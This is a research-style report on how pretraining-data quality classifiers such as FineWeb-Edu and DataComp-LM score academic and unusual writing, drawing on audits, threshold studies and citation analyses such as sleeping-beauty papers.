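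Under a literal reading, a research article can earn at most three points, just enough to pass. An article on a subject that schools don't teach, such as the transmission of a medieval manuscript, would probably stop at two. The difference matters because a large amount of text scores just below the threshold. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that a version of FineWeb-Edu with a threshold of 2 contains 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as with a threshold of 3. Presentation can also change the filter's decision. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that reformatting pages to look like Wikipedia reversed the decision on about 7% of them.

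The prompt makes it look as if FineWeb-Edu should be short of academic prose, but a test of the finished dataset points the other way. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on FineWeb and another on FineWeb-Edu, then measured how well each predicted text from other sources. They report perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

| Text to predict | Model trained on FineWeb | Model trained on FineWeb-Edu |
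|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| peS2o, a collection of academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia on fields of mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia on the arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary web pages from Common Crawl | 14.5 | 18.3 |

This is probably because most of what the filter removes resembles a research paper even less than a school lesson does. The team compared topics and found that the filter cut back pages on entertainment, business and travel and raised the share on education and history. The remaining text is closer to academic writing on average, though the filter may also have removed many individual research pages, which the team did not count. The higher perplexity on books and on the arts suggests that this dataset may be poorly suited to literary scholarship.

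Longpre and colleagues' classifier marked down research writing more clearly, scoring academic and biomedical text among the lowest in quality, well behind books and Wikipedia. Yet when they filtered the training text, answers to academic and biomedical questions improved the most. So filtering with a classifier can improve a model's average performance in a field even when the classifier gives that field's literature low scores.

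### Why a typical document can rank below an unusual one

If a classifier separates the reference set from the pool as well as anything could, and sees equal numbers of documents from each, its score for a document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>pool</sub>(*x*)).

Here *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) and *p*<sub>pool</sub>(*x*) are densities, which measure how common documents like *x* are in the reference set and in the pool.

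Suppose one document has a density of 0.02 in the reference set and 0.001 in the pool, which gives it a score of 0.02 / 0.021, or 0.95. A second document has densities of 0.05 and 0.02, which give it a score of 0.05 / 0.07, or 0.71. The second is two and a half times as typical of the reference set, but it ranks lower because documents like it are also common in the pool. If the reference set were Wikipedia, the first might be an article on a chemical element and the second a footballer's biography, since the web has many other pages about footballers. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is 20 for the first document and 2.5 for the second.

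The formula has no term for merit. A sound paper and a flawed one with the same subject and style have about the same densities, so they get about the same score.

Rarity alone does not lower a document's score. A kind of writing that makes up one document in a million in both the reference set and the pool scores 0.5. The score falls below 0.5 when a kind of writing is rarer in the reference set than in the pool. If a small school of philosophy accounts for one document in a million in the pool and one in ten million in the reference set, its papers score 0.09, and almost any threshold would exclude them.

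Real classifiers have less evidence than this. A training sample like the one in DataComp-LM, with 200,000 documents from each class, would probably contain no papers from that school at all. The classifier would have to score those papers by the words and phrases they share with other documents. For very unusual work, the score is close to a guess and could be too high or too low.

### Better benchmark scores without a closer match

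The ratio explains a puzzle in the experiments that Nait Saada and colleagues ran on models with 350 million parameters. They filtered the pool using five reference sets, keeping progressively smaller shares of it. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a mathematical reference set, where accuracy dipped at the strictest setting, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

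If the filter worked by making the corpus resemble the reference set, models trained on more strictly filtered text should also have become better at predicting text from that set. For four of the five sets, prediction improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. For two of these four, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Prediction kept improving for the fifth set, which consisted of the ARC-Easy questions themselves.

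The reason is that a strict threshold also excludes part of the reference set. In the example above, a threshold of 0.8 would remove every document like the second one, even though such documents are more typical of the reference set. To test this, the team divided KnowledgePile, a reference set of a million documents rich in factual content, into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth. The top tenth was also closer to the ARC-Easy questions than the rest, so benchmark scores could rise while the overall match got worse.

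Importance sampling, another selection method, gave the opposite result. It tries to reproduce the mix of documents in the reference set, including those that are also common in the pool. When the reference set was OpenOrca, a set of questions and model-written answers, models trained on data selected this way predicted the reference set better than models trained on classifier-filtered data, but had lower benchmark accuracy.

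The team also tested whether developers would be better off with a larger reference set. They used OpenOrca to select 20% of the pool as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it reached 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with the new set as its reference and kept only the top 1% of the resulting ranking, which gave 53.8%. Training on a filtered selection can therefore produce a higher benchmark score than training on the reference text it was chosen to resemble. This should worry anyone who has carefully assembled a field's best work as a reference set, because the filter may discard the parts of that work that most resemble ordinary writing.

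One classifier also learned an irrelevant preference for short documents. It was trained on OpenOrca, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages. Removing the shortest examples from OpenOrca didn't remove the bias, which disappeared only when the team chose negative examples from the pool that were also short. The classifier trained on KnowledgePile had no such preference. A developer who didn't check for this bias could lose long essays and full papers because of their length, and would see no sign of it in the benchmark scores.

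A further experiment tested whether the classifier's scores rank documents by quality. The researchers reasoned that cleaner text is easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should sometimes predict messier text better than a model trained on the messier text itself. They confirmed this by scrambling words in some documents. Models trained on collections with few scrambled documents generally predicted heavily scrambled collections better than models trained on those collections. Ranking documents by classifier score did not produce this pattern. Models trained on documents from the middle of the ranking predicted the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%. The researchers suggest that the middle may be more varied.

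### How the best threshold changes with computation

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that the average accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the quality filter tightened. Early work had assumed that stricter filters were better. Gao used GPT-3's random-threshold method with a classifier trained to recognise OpenWebText2, and built a 40-gigabyte training set at each of six settings, which discarded from 41% to 93% of documents. Stricter settings required more of Common Crawl to reach the same size.

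Gao's explanation was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimise for it. As the filter gets stricter, the surviving documents share more superficial features with the reference set, and good text of other kinds disappears. Gao checked this by training separate classifiers to recognise two other kinds of writing, books and biomedical abstracts from PubMed. The share of text resembling books stayed roughly constant until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then fell sharply. The share resembling PubMed abstracts began to fall earlier.

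This is direct evidence that a quality classifier can reduce the share of research-like prose as its threshold rises. If the filter had favoured good writing of every kind, the share of abstracts should have grown, since junk pages look nothing like them. However, the experiment tracks only the type of writing, so it can't show whether the lost documents were strong examples of it.

Other experiments found that stricter was better over the range they tried. Li and colleagues got a score of 41.0 by keeping the top 10%, 39.8 with 15% and 38.7 with 20%. Mizrahi and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such results. They trained more than 500 models, using between about 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations each, and fitted curves to predict which threshold would do best at each level. The best share to keep rose with the amount of computation. For DCLM-RefinedWeb, a pool of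 24 trillion tokens that had already passed cleaning rules, they estimate it as

best share kept (%) = 0.006 × *C*<sup>0.14</sup>,

where *C* is the number of operations. That gives about 4% at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and 10% at 10<sup>23</sup>. On Nemotron-CC, a pool that includes text rewritten by models, the formula was 0.00004 × *C*<sup>0.25</sup>, or about 22% at 10<sup>23</sup>. Of the four shares they tested there, 30% came out best at that level. A small model benefits from a narrow selection, while a large one has enough capacity to learn from more varied and messier text.

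The choice of threshold greatly affects how much strong work the filter keeps. Under the simple model from the start of the report, with a correlation of 0.3 between score and merit, a filter that keeps 3% of the pool keeps only about 8% of the best tenth of papers. Keeping 10% of the pool retains 22% of those papers, and keeping 30% retains half.

It is less clear how far to trust the formulas. If they held indefinitely, the first would reach 100% at about 10<sup>30</sup> operations and the second at about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the estimates for the two pools differ by a factor of tens of thousands. The researchers chose this type of curve for its simplicity and point out that another might fit better at extreme scales. The shift was also much more gradual when they held the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer. Nait Saada and colleagues, working with smaller models, found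 no clear relationship between computation and the best threshold once they allowed for noise. They suspect the results disagree because the other team extrapolated.

All these thresholds are best for benchmarks. None of the teams looked for the threshold that keeps the most strong work in any field.

### Training on everything

Mohri and colleagues followed this trend to the extreme case of no filtering. In their 670-million-token sample, the larger models did best when trained on raw text. They then tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, this time comparing raw text with only one filtered version, the text cleaned by RefinedWeb's rules.

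The larger the pool of raw text, the more passes a model trained on it needed to outperform one trained on filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three over a pool of 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Smaller models needed far more passes, and a model with 80 million parameters trained on the largest raw pool never caught up.

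The team calculated their projection of about 10<sup>30</sup> operations for the full 240-trillion-token crawl in two ways. One assumed that a training run uses 600 tokens per parameter, and the other assumed that it makes four passes over the data. The agreement between the two is reassuring, but the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest pool the team tested.

It also doesn't show when raw text would overtake the output of a quality classifier, because RefinedWeb's filtering rules don't include one. The team tested classifier-filtered text only with the smallest pool, where the full pipeline left about 14 million tokens. A model trained on that text might have done worse simply because there was so little of it. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of classifier-selected text, and models trained on the raw pool still did better, given enough parameters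 and training. It is not known whether they would at full scale.

Large models tolerated junk text well. The researchers added web pages with their words in random order, up to eight times the amount of text in the original pool. A model with 15 million parameters got worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where it was still improving when training stopped. The researchers suggest that scrambled text still carries information about which words belong together, because "France" and "Paris" appear in the same document whatever their order. They also give a mathematical argument, for a much simpler kind of model, that a model with enough capacity can handle bad data separately from good data.

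They make an exception for text that looks good but is false. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it, whatever the model's size. To estimate how common such text is, they took questions from four MMLU subjects, searched Common Crawl for documents with matching keywords and used a language model to judge whether each document supported the correct answer. For medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it; for world religions, the averages were 5.9 and zero. They conclude that actively harmful text is fairly rare, though they describe the study as very brief. Exam questions have settled answers that many pages repeat, so the result may not apply to disputed or specialised questions.

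The paper includes a simple model of when a filter helps with such a question. It treats a trained model's answer as a vote among the training documents most similar to the question. Filtering then improves the answer only if it keeps a larger share of the correct documents than of the incorrect ones. Suppose ten documents address an obscure point and six are correct. A filter that keeps one of the six and two of the other four lowers the correct share from 60% to 33%. This could easily happen if the correct documents are technical papers and the incorrect ones are fluent popular articles. The paper itself notes that a filter that removes 99% of a pool may remove nearly everything relevant to a given question.

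The no-filter result is encouraging for strong but obscure work, because a classifier's false rejects will no longer matter if developers eventually have enough computation to train on everything they collect. Until then, the case for looser thresholds gets stronger as training runs grow. But Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predicted three large collections of general web, educational and machine-written text, and how they scored on easy benchmarks. A 10,000-token paper would be one part in 24 billion of the full pool, far too small to affect any of those measures, so a model could improve on all of them without learning anything from that paper. To test whether models learn from such papers, researchers would need to identify strong papers that a filter drops, train models with and without them, and ask the models about the papers' contents.

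## Testing quality classifiers against other judgements of merit

To find out whether a careful reader would agree with a filter's scores, researchers need texts that people have already judged, such as fact-checked news, graded essays or prize-winning books. Without those judgements, researchers can show that the filter scores some subjects or styles higher than others, but not which texts it wrongly accepts or rejects.

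### News, exam essays and Pulitzer winners

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from its published description. They trained it to distinguish an approximation of GPT-3's reference set from random Common Crawl pages, and it correctly classified 91.7% of the text they held back for testing. They then ran it on three kinds of writing that other people had judged.

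For news, they used a published list that rates outlets for factual reliability, and scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (*p* = 0.085), which compares the share of each group that falls below every possible score and finds the largest difference. For this *p*-value and these sample sizes, the largest difference is about 2 percentage points, so a filter with any fixed threshold would keep nearly the same share of both groups.

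This is fairly direct evidence of false accepts. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some of the 7,700 articles are probably accurate, but a filter that could detect unreliable reporting should still have scored the group lower.

The classifier scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The correlation between its scores and the examiners' grades was only 0.12, so grades accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in scores. The grade and the question that the student answered together explained 71%, nearly all of it due to the question.

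The researchers' fitted model predicts a score of about 0.08 for a highly graded essay on whether it is best to travel in a group, and about 0.70 for a poorly graded essay on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are. Under GPT-3's random threshold, the travel essay would have a 0.3% chance of entering the corpus and the advertising essay a 9% chance. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the travel question tends to elicit personal experiences, which are probably rarer in the reference set than discussions of products and advertising.

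In this test, a preference for certain topics produced false accepts and false rejects. But TOEFL grades measure how well someone writes English under exam conditions, which is only loosely related to the merit of a scholarly work.

The third test used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Nonfiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored even lower than fan fiction. Of the study's tests, this one comes closest to direct evidence of false rejects, because a jury had judged each book outstanding. Some of the winners came from Books3, the collection that also supplied books for the reference set, which should have raised their scores if anything.

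However, the comparison is between genres. The researchers did not compare prize-winning poetry with ordinary poetry, so the result can't show whether the classifier recognises merit within a genre. Literary juries also have preferences. The paper cites a 2016 count in which 84% of Pulitzers since 1918 had gone to white authors and 84% to men.

In their largest test, Gururangan and colleagues scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and found higher scores at larger schools and in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. A score one percentage point higher was associated with a doubling of local home values, and all the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject made a bigger difference. Opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than pieces about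 food. The test had no separate measure of merit, and students at wealthier schools might also write better articles, so it shows a preference but doesn't establish that the preference is an error.

### Whose web pages the filters keep

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about the wider web. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and paired each about page with a random page from the same site. They used the about page to work out who ran the site, then applied ten filters to the other page.

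To find website authors' occupations and other roles, the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a model to spot the words people use to describe themselves, such as "chef" and "author" in "I am a chef and author". Its F1 score on test sentences was about 90%. For location, they used software that matches place names to a geographic database, and assigned each site to the country that its about page mentioned most. When they checked 200 pages by hand, about 79% of the sites with a country label were from or based in that country.

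Four of the ten filters were classifiers with different reference sets, and four were language detectors. Another scored each page by how well a simple model of Wikipedia text predicts it. The last was a set of rules from Gopher, a Google DeepMind model, covering length, repetition, symbols and common words.

The Gopher rules removed 19% of pages from legal sites and 47% of pages from fashion sites. A third of the fashion pages failed the length rule, which requires between 50 and 100,000 words. A quarter were too repetitive, and a fifth had too few common English words. The researchers read some pages from fashion sites and online shops and found many lists of product names and specifications, which had probably accompanied pictures. The gap therefore reflects how shops lay out their pages more than the worth of writing on fashion.

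To compare the classifiers, Lucy and colleagues simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages by score. If a classifier had no preferences, it would keep about 10% of every group. In practice, pages by academic and technical authors did much better than that:

| Group | Reference set | Share of pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| University and research sites | Wikipedia | 26% |
| University and research sites | GPT-3's mix | 22% |
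| University and research sites | Pages linked from Reddit | 16% |
| Research fellows | Wikipedia | 28% |
| Historians | GPT-3's mix | 34% |
| Software engineers | Pages linked from Reddit | 34% |

When the researchers simulated dropping only the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, the classifier with GPT-3's mix dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages and 23% of estate agents'. Pages by people in occupations that the public considers prestigious tended to score higher, though the correlations were only about 0.17 to 0.23.

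These results are evidence against the idea that classifiers generally give low scores to scholarly writing. The classifier trained on Reddit links favoured programmers, while the one trained on Wikipedia favoured composers and opera singers.

Some language detectors removed a disproportionate share of pages by the same authors. One of them, CLD2, gave so many pages a near-perfect score that the researchers could only set its cut-off to remove 5.2% of pages. It removed 8% of pages from university and research sites, 8% of translators' pages, 9% of language teachers' pages and 13% of pages by self-described laureates, the worst-affected group. The Wikipedia-trained classifier favoured laureates most, placing 35% of their pages in its top tenth. Developers usually detect language first, so a detector can remove pages that a quality classifier would have favoured.

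Every page in the study had already passed a looser check for English. Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that language detectors had marked as foreign and found English text containing names of people, products and places outside English-speaking countries. Other pages did mix languages. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page linked to East Asia as one linked to Northern Europe. Removing an English page for not being in English is a mistake whatever the page's merit, so these results are direct evidence of error, but they don't show how much strong work the detectors removed.

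The findings show which pages the classifiers prefer, but not whether those pages are better, because nobody judged their quality. A random page from a historian's website could also be a list of upcoming talks rather than a history paper. Topic, region, page length and type of author together explained only 4 to 12% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation was between pages alike in these respects, and we can't tell from the study whether the better pages among them scored higher.

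### Changing the style of a page but not its content

Pages by different authors can differ in both style and content, so Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz scored the same content in two styles. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones released by Nvidia. The last column below gives the share of pages that scored 2 or lower before rewriting but passed the usual threshold of 3 afterwards.

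| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives a figure of about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. The table follows the results section, which attributes it to the Mixtral classifier.)

An extra 6% is a lot for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb. One of the rewritten pages was a customer's note about a cup of tea with chocolate chips. It scored 0.52 as a chatty review and 2.76 as an encyclopedia entry headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", which FineWeb-Edu's developers would have rounded up to a pass. The score of a classroom activity on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

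Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz treat such pages as false accepts, which seems right for the tea example. The same result suggests that false rejects happen too, since a sound page written informally could fail when a tidier version would pass. But nobody checked which of the two scores was right for each page, so the study doesn't measure how often either error occurs. The prompt behind FineWeb-Edu rewards clear organisation, so part of the rise is what its developers intended. The rewriting model may also have changed some facts, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge.

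The researchers also checked the ratings that these classifiers learn from. Three master's students rated each of 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that produced FineWeb-Edu's training ratings. The researchers conclude that Llama 3.1 rates pages too highly.

That figure probably overstates the difference for ordinary pages. The researchers chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and sampled them evenly across Llama's ratings, although most web pages get low ratings. Pages that a model rates highly tend to include some it has overrated, so independent raters would usually score them lower even if the model were right on average. The students also judged usefulness for school teaching, so their ratings are weak evidence of the merit of research.

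All three classifiers use an embedding model that processes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits a paper into pieces before scoring it, the score depends on little more than the title, abstract and opening paragraphs. A flaw in the method section or an original argument on page 12 would have no effect on the score.

Developers are now extending these classifiers to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about five million web pages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DataComp-LM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. Language models trained on the top 10% of pages in each language did about as well as models trained on text selected by existing multilingual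 filters, including on tests of regional knowledge.

Many of the smaller languages lack good benchmarks, so for some of them the team checked whether the classifier scored model-written encyclopedia articles above ordinary web pages. A classifier that responded only to encyclopedic style would pass this test, and a philosophical dialogue in one of those languages might score low without anyone noticing.

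Reading a few pages is also a weak safeguard. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) inspected the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring samples from each classifier and confirmed that the top ones were well structured and full of knowledge and the bottom ones were poor. But these samples leave out the pages near the threshold, where a small change in style could decide whether a page is kept.

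### How academic writing fares in newer filters

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, measured how two widely used quality classifiers change the share of academic writing in web text. They trained models to sort 200 billion tokens of cleaned and deduplicated web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. One format, academic writing, covers research papers, abstracts, theses and literature reviews. For each classifier, they kept the 30 billion highest-scoring tokens, about 15% of the total, and recorded how the mix of topics and formats changed.

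Academic writing made up 2.7% of the original text, 9.7% of the FineWeb-Edu selection and 4.9% of the DataComp-LM selection. From such figures it is possible to estimate how much of each kind of text survived:

| Kind of text | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 15% | 15% |
| Academic writing | 54% | 27% |
| Encyclopedic and similar articles | 63% | 29% |
| Creative writing | 10% | 43% |
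| Science and technology (topic) | 58% | 31% |
| Literature, including philosophy and linguistics (topic) | 18% | 24% |
| Product pages | 5% | 4% |

Both classifiers favour academic writing, which agrees with Lucy and colleagues' results for older filters. However, FineWeb-Edu drops almost half of it and DataComp-LM drops nearly three-quarters. A filtered corpus can therefore have a high share of research and still lack most of the research in the pool. FineWeb-Edu's low figure for literature and philosophy fits the concern that a rating prompt based on school teaching suits some disciplines better than others.

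Some of the dropped papers were surely weak, so these figures are not rates of false rejects. The study doesn't report whether the classifiers kept the better papers. If DataComp-LM chose at random among academic pages, it would drop nearly three-quarters of the strong papers. To keep them all, it would have to rank academic pages by merit very well, and no study here shows that it can.

Another experiment suggests that FineWeb-Edu's success comes mostly from choosing the right kinds of page. Wettig and colleagues built a corpus with the same proportions of topics and formats as the FineWeb-Edu selection, but filled each category with random pages. The resulting model got 84% of the improvement in average benchmark accuracy that the real selection gave. The figure for DataComp-LM was only 35%, so its classifier does more to separate pages within a category. The experiment doesn't show what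 distinguishes the pages it prefers, which could be style, spelling or soundness.

High scores are so common among biomedical papers that they reveal little about individual ones. *Biomed-Enriched* (2025) rated paragraphs from PubMed articles for educational value. It gave a rating of 4 to 86.9% of paragraphs from reviews, 78.7% from studies and 57.0% from clinical cases. A rating shared by nearly four in five study paragraphs can't separate a careful trial from a careless one. The lower figure for clinical cases seems to reflect another preference for a type of writing, since a case report can be excellent without explaining much general medicine.

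Developers can change such preferences by rewriting the prompt. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a paper on training medical models, adapted FineWeb-Edu's scale from school teaching to medical education. That could stop a filter from penalising technical papers, but the new scale still measures usefulness for teaching, so a well-explained study with a faulty analysis could score highly.

None of these audits had anyone read the papers that a classifier dropped. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for filters that remove offensive or sexual text. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences from Common Crawl and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. One flagged sentence was a critic's remark about a Black woman singer of the early 1970s.

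The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% is not a general error rate. Agreement between the two students was also only moderate after correcting for chance. But unlike comparisons of average scores, the design produces examples of wrongly removed text that a reader can examine.

### What benchmark scores can justify

A developer could object that these tests are irrelevant because filters are designed to produce models that do well on benchmarks, not to judge merit. Some developers state this purpose explicitly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which it describes as a proxy for benchmark performance and "not intrinsic document quality".

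An experiment by Li and colleagues supports the reply. They had three people judge each page in a sample of web text, then compared the majority verdicts with the scores of several filters. The filter that uses a language model to rate whether a page is helpful agreed best with the human judges. It scored a page they approved of above one they didn't about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for both the best and the worst of the fastText classifiers. Yet training on the text it selected produced a worse model than training on the text selected by several of the fastText classifiers. Li and colleagues conclude that human intuition may not reliably identify the most useful training documents.

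That is a good reason for someone building a general assistant to choose the fastText classifier, but not to treat benchmark success as evidence that a filter selects strong work, since the filter closest to human judgement did worse on the benchmarks. The human judges agreed with each other only 71% of the time, and they were assessing ordinary web pages, so their verdicts are at best a rough guide to merit.

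Another problem with the reply is that the most useful text differs from one benchmark to another. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would give the best results on each of two benchmarks. The mix contained 16.8% academic writing for MMLU, an exam benchmark, but 1.9% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, which is less than in the unfiltered text. A developer's choice of benchmark therefore affects how much academic writing the corpus will contain.

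Benchmark gains don't extend to every kind of text either. When Longpre and colleagues filtered their training data for quality, question answering improved in every domain they tested except books. Benchmark scores can also be a poor measure of ability in a particular field. *Gaperon* used a language model to judge how several models continued recent arXiv papers. The judge preferred the Gaperon model with 8 billion parameters to OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, although Gaperon did worse on science benchmarks. This is only modest evidence, because the judge assessed grammar, coherence, realism, originality and style, not whether the science was correct.

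The reply fails when someone uses the scores to decide which works represent a field. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic web pages, shows how easily that could happen. Its developers combine seven labels, including educational value and freedom from advertising, into a score from 0 to 132. They call it a "convenience ranking" and say they did not calibrate it against human judgement. But they release the documents sorted from highest score to lowest, so anyone who takes the top of the file to get a smaller corpus will be using that ranking to choose among academic texts.

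## Whether citations and peer review identify strong work

Someone choosing among academic papers can use scholars' existing judgements. A citation count shows how often other authors mentioned a paper, and publication in a selective journal shows that editors and reviewers approved of it. Both partly reflect a paper's merit, but they also depend on its age, the size of its field and the taste of the people judging it.

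### What raises a citation count

Authors cite papers for many reasons besides soundness. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists cite mainly to persuade readers that their own work is valuable, and that they cite only a small fraction of the relevant sources. A striking result that supports the author's case is more persuasive than an equally careful but dull one. Methods papers can collect citations from everyone who uses the method, and survey articles can collect citations that would otherwise go to the studies they summarise.

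Topic and presentation also affect citations. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict which of two computational linguistics papers had more citations per month. A model given only titles and abstracts was right 66.5% of the time, and one given only methodology sections was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this predictability probably comes from subject and framing, since a reader can't check an experiment from its abstract, though a good paper may well have a good abstract.

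Citations also attract more citations, partly because researchers find papers in other papers' reference lists. In Derek de Solla Price's model of cumulative advantage, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, simulated a version in which the chance is proportional to that number plus one, so that uncited papers can receive a first citation.

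Suppose two equally good papers start with no citations, and each paper's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to one plus the number it already has. After 100 citations, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 is equally likely, so one of the papers has at least 80 of them about 42% of the time. If a coin toss decided each citation, a split that uneven would happen about once in a billion tries. Papers of equal merit can therefore end up with very different citation counts.

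Most papers' yearly citations peak early and then decline, and later models allow for this ageing. Some also give each paper a fitness value for its perceived novelty and importance, so merit can affect how often it is cited. But as Ke and colleagues point out, all these models imply that a paper without early citations will never have many.

Crowded fields may make it harder for new papers to get noticed. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that readers with too much to read fall back on well-known papers, and that many new ideas arriving together prevent any one of them from spreading. In electrical and electronic engineering, citations became more concentrated as the field grew:

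| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

Rankings also changed less in larger fields. Across all subjects, the predicted correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. A paper that reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there in the smaller field and less than a year in the larger one, which suggests that papers in larger fields rarely build up a reputation gradually.

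Part of the stability may be statistical. Two papers with 20 and 25 citations can swap places by chance much more easily than two with 2,000 and 2,500. Chu and Evans acknowledge that they can't rule out other causes, although field size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time. Earlier evidence on whether citation is narrowing was mixed. *A De in the life of cholera* reports that Evans found scientists citing fewer journals and articles, while another team found the opposite. Chu and Evans show that it is harder for new papers to get noticed in large fields, but they had no measure of merit, so they don't show that the overlooked papers deserved more attention.

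### Papers recognised decades late

Some papers go almost uncited for decades and then become famous. Researchers call them sleeping beauties, and they are the most direct evidence that a citation count can miss important work. Ke and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing each paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year. If *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of citations in year *t*, and the best year is *m*, the line is

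ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> = *c*<sub>0</sub> + (*c*<sub>*m*</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>) × *t* / *m*,

and the paper's "beauty coefficient" is

*B* = Σ (ℓ<sub>*t*</sub> − *c*<sub>*t*</sub>) / max(1, *c*<sub>*t*</sub>), summed from *t* = 0 to *m*.

A paper with no citations for 20 years and then 40 in year 20 has a *B* of 380. If it had instead received 10 a year from year 1 through year 19, its *B* would be 19, because the denominator shrinks the gap in any year when people were already citing it.

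The researchers calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers in Web of Science, an index of journals, and separately for 385,000 physics papers. Scores ranged from low to extremely high, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. When the researchers shuffled the physics citations at random, keeping each paper's citation total and the order of publication, no paper scored above 30, whereas one physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722 in the real data.

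The 15 highest scorers include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, and Edwin Wilson's 1927 paper on a confidence interval for proportions. By the team's measure, citations of Pearson's paper began rising sharply in 2002 and citations of Wilson's in 1999. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper, which questioned whether quantum mechanics is complete, began its rise in 1994. A filter based on 1980 citation counts would have underrated all three.

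However, some of these papers were known even while they were rarely cited. Physicists debated the Einstein paper from the year it appeared, and principal component analysis was in common use long before 2002. Many researchers used such ideas without citing the originals, so a low citation count doesn't always mean that competent readers overlooked the work.

Papers can also become famous late for reasons other than merit. Wayne Zachary's 1977 paper on conflict in a small group drew little notice for about 30 years, until network scientists adopted its data as a standard test for their algorithms. Their use of the data had little to do with whether Zachary's explanation of the conflict was right. Late recognition typically comes from outside a paper's own field. For about 80% of the 1,000 papers with the highest *B*, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

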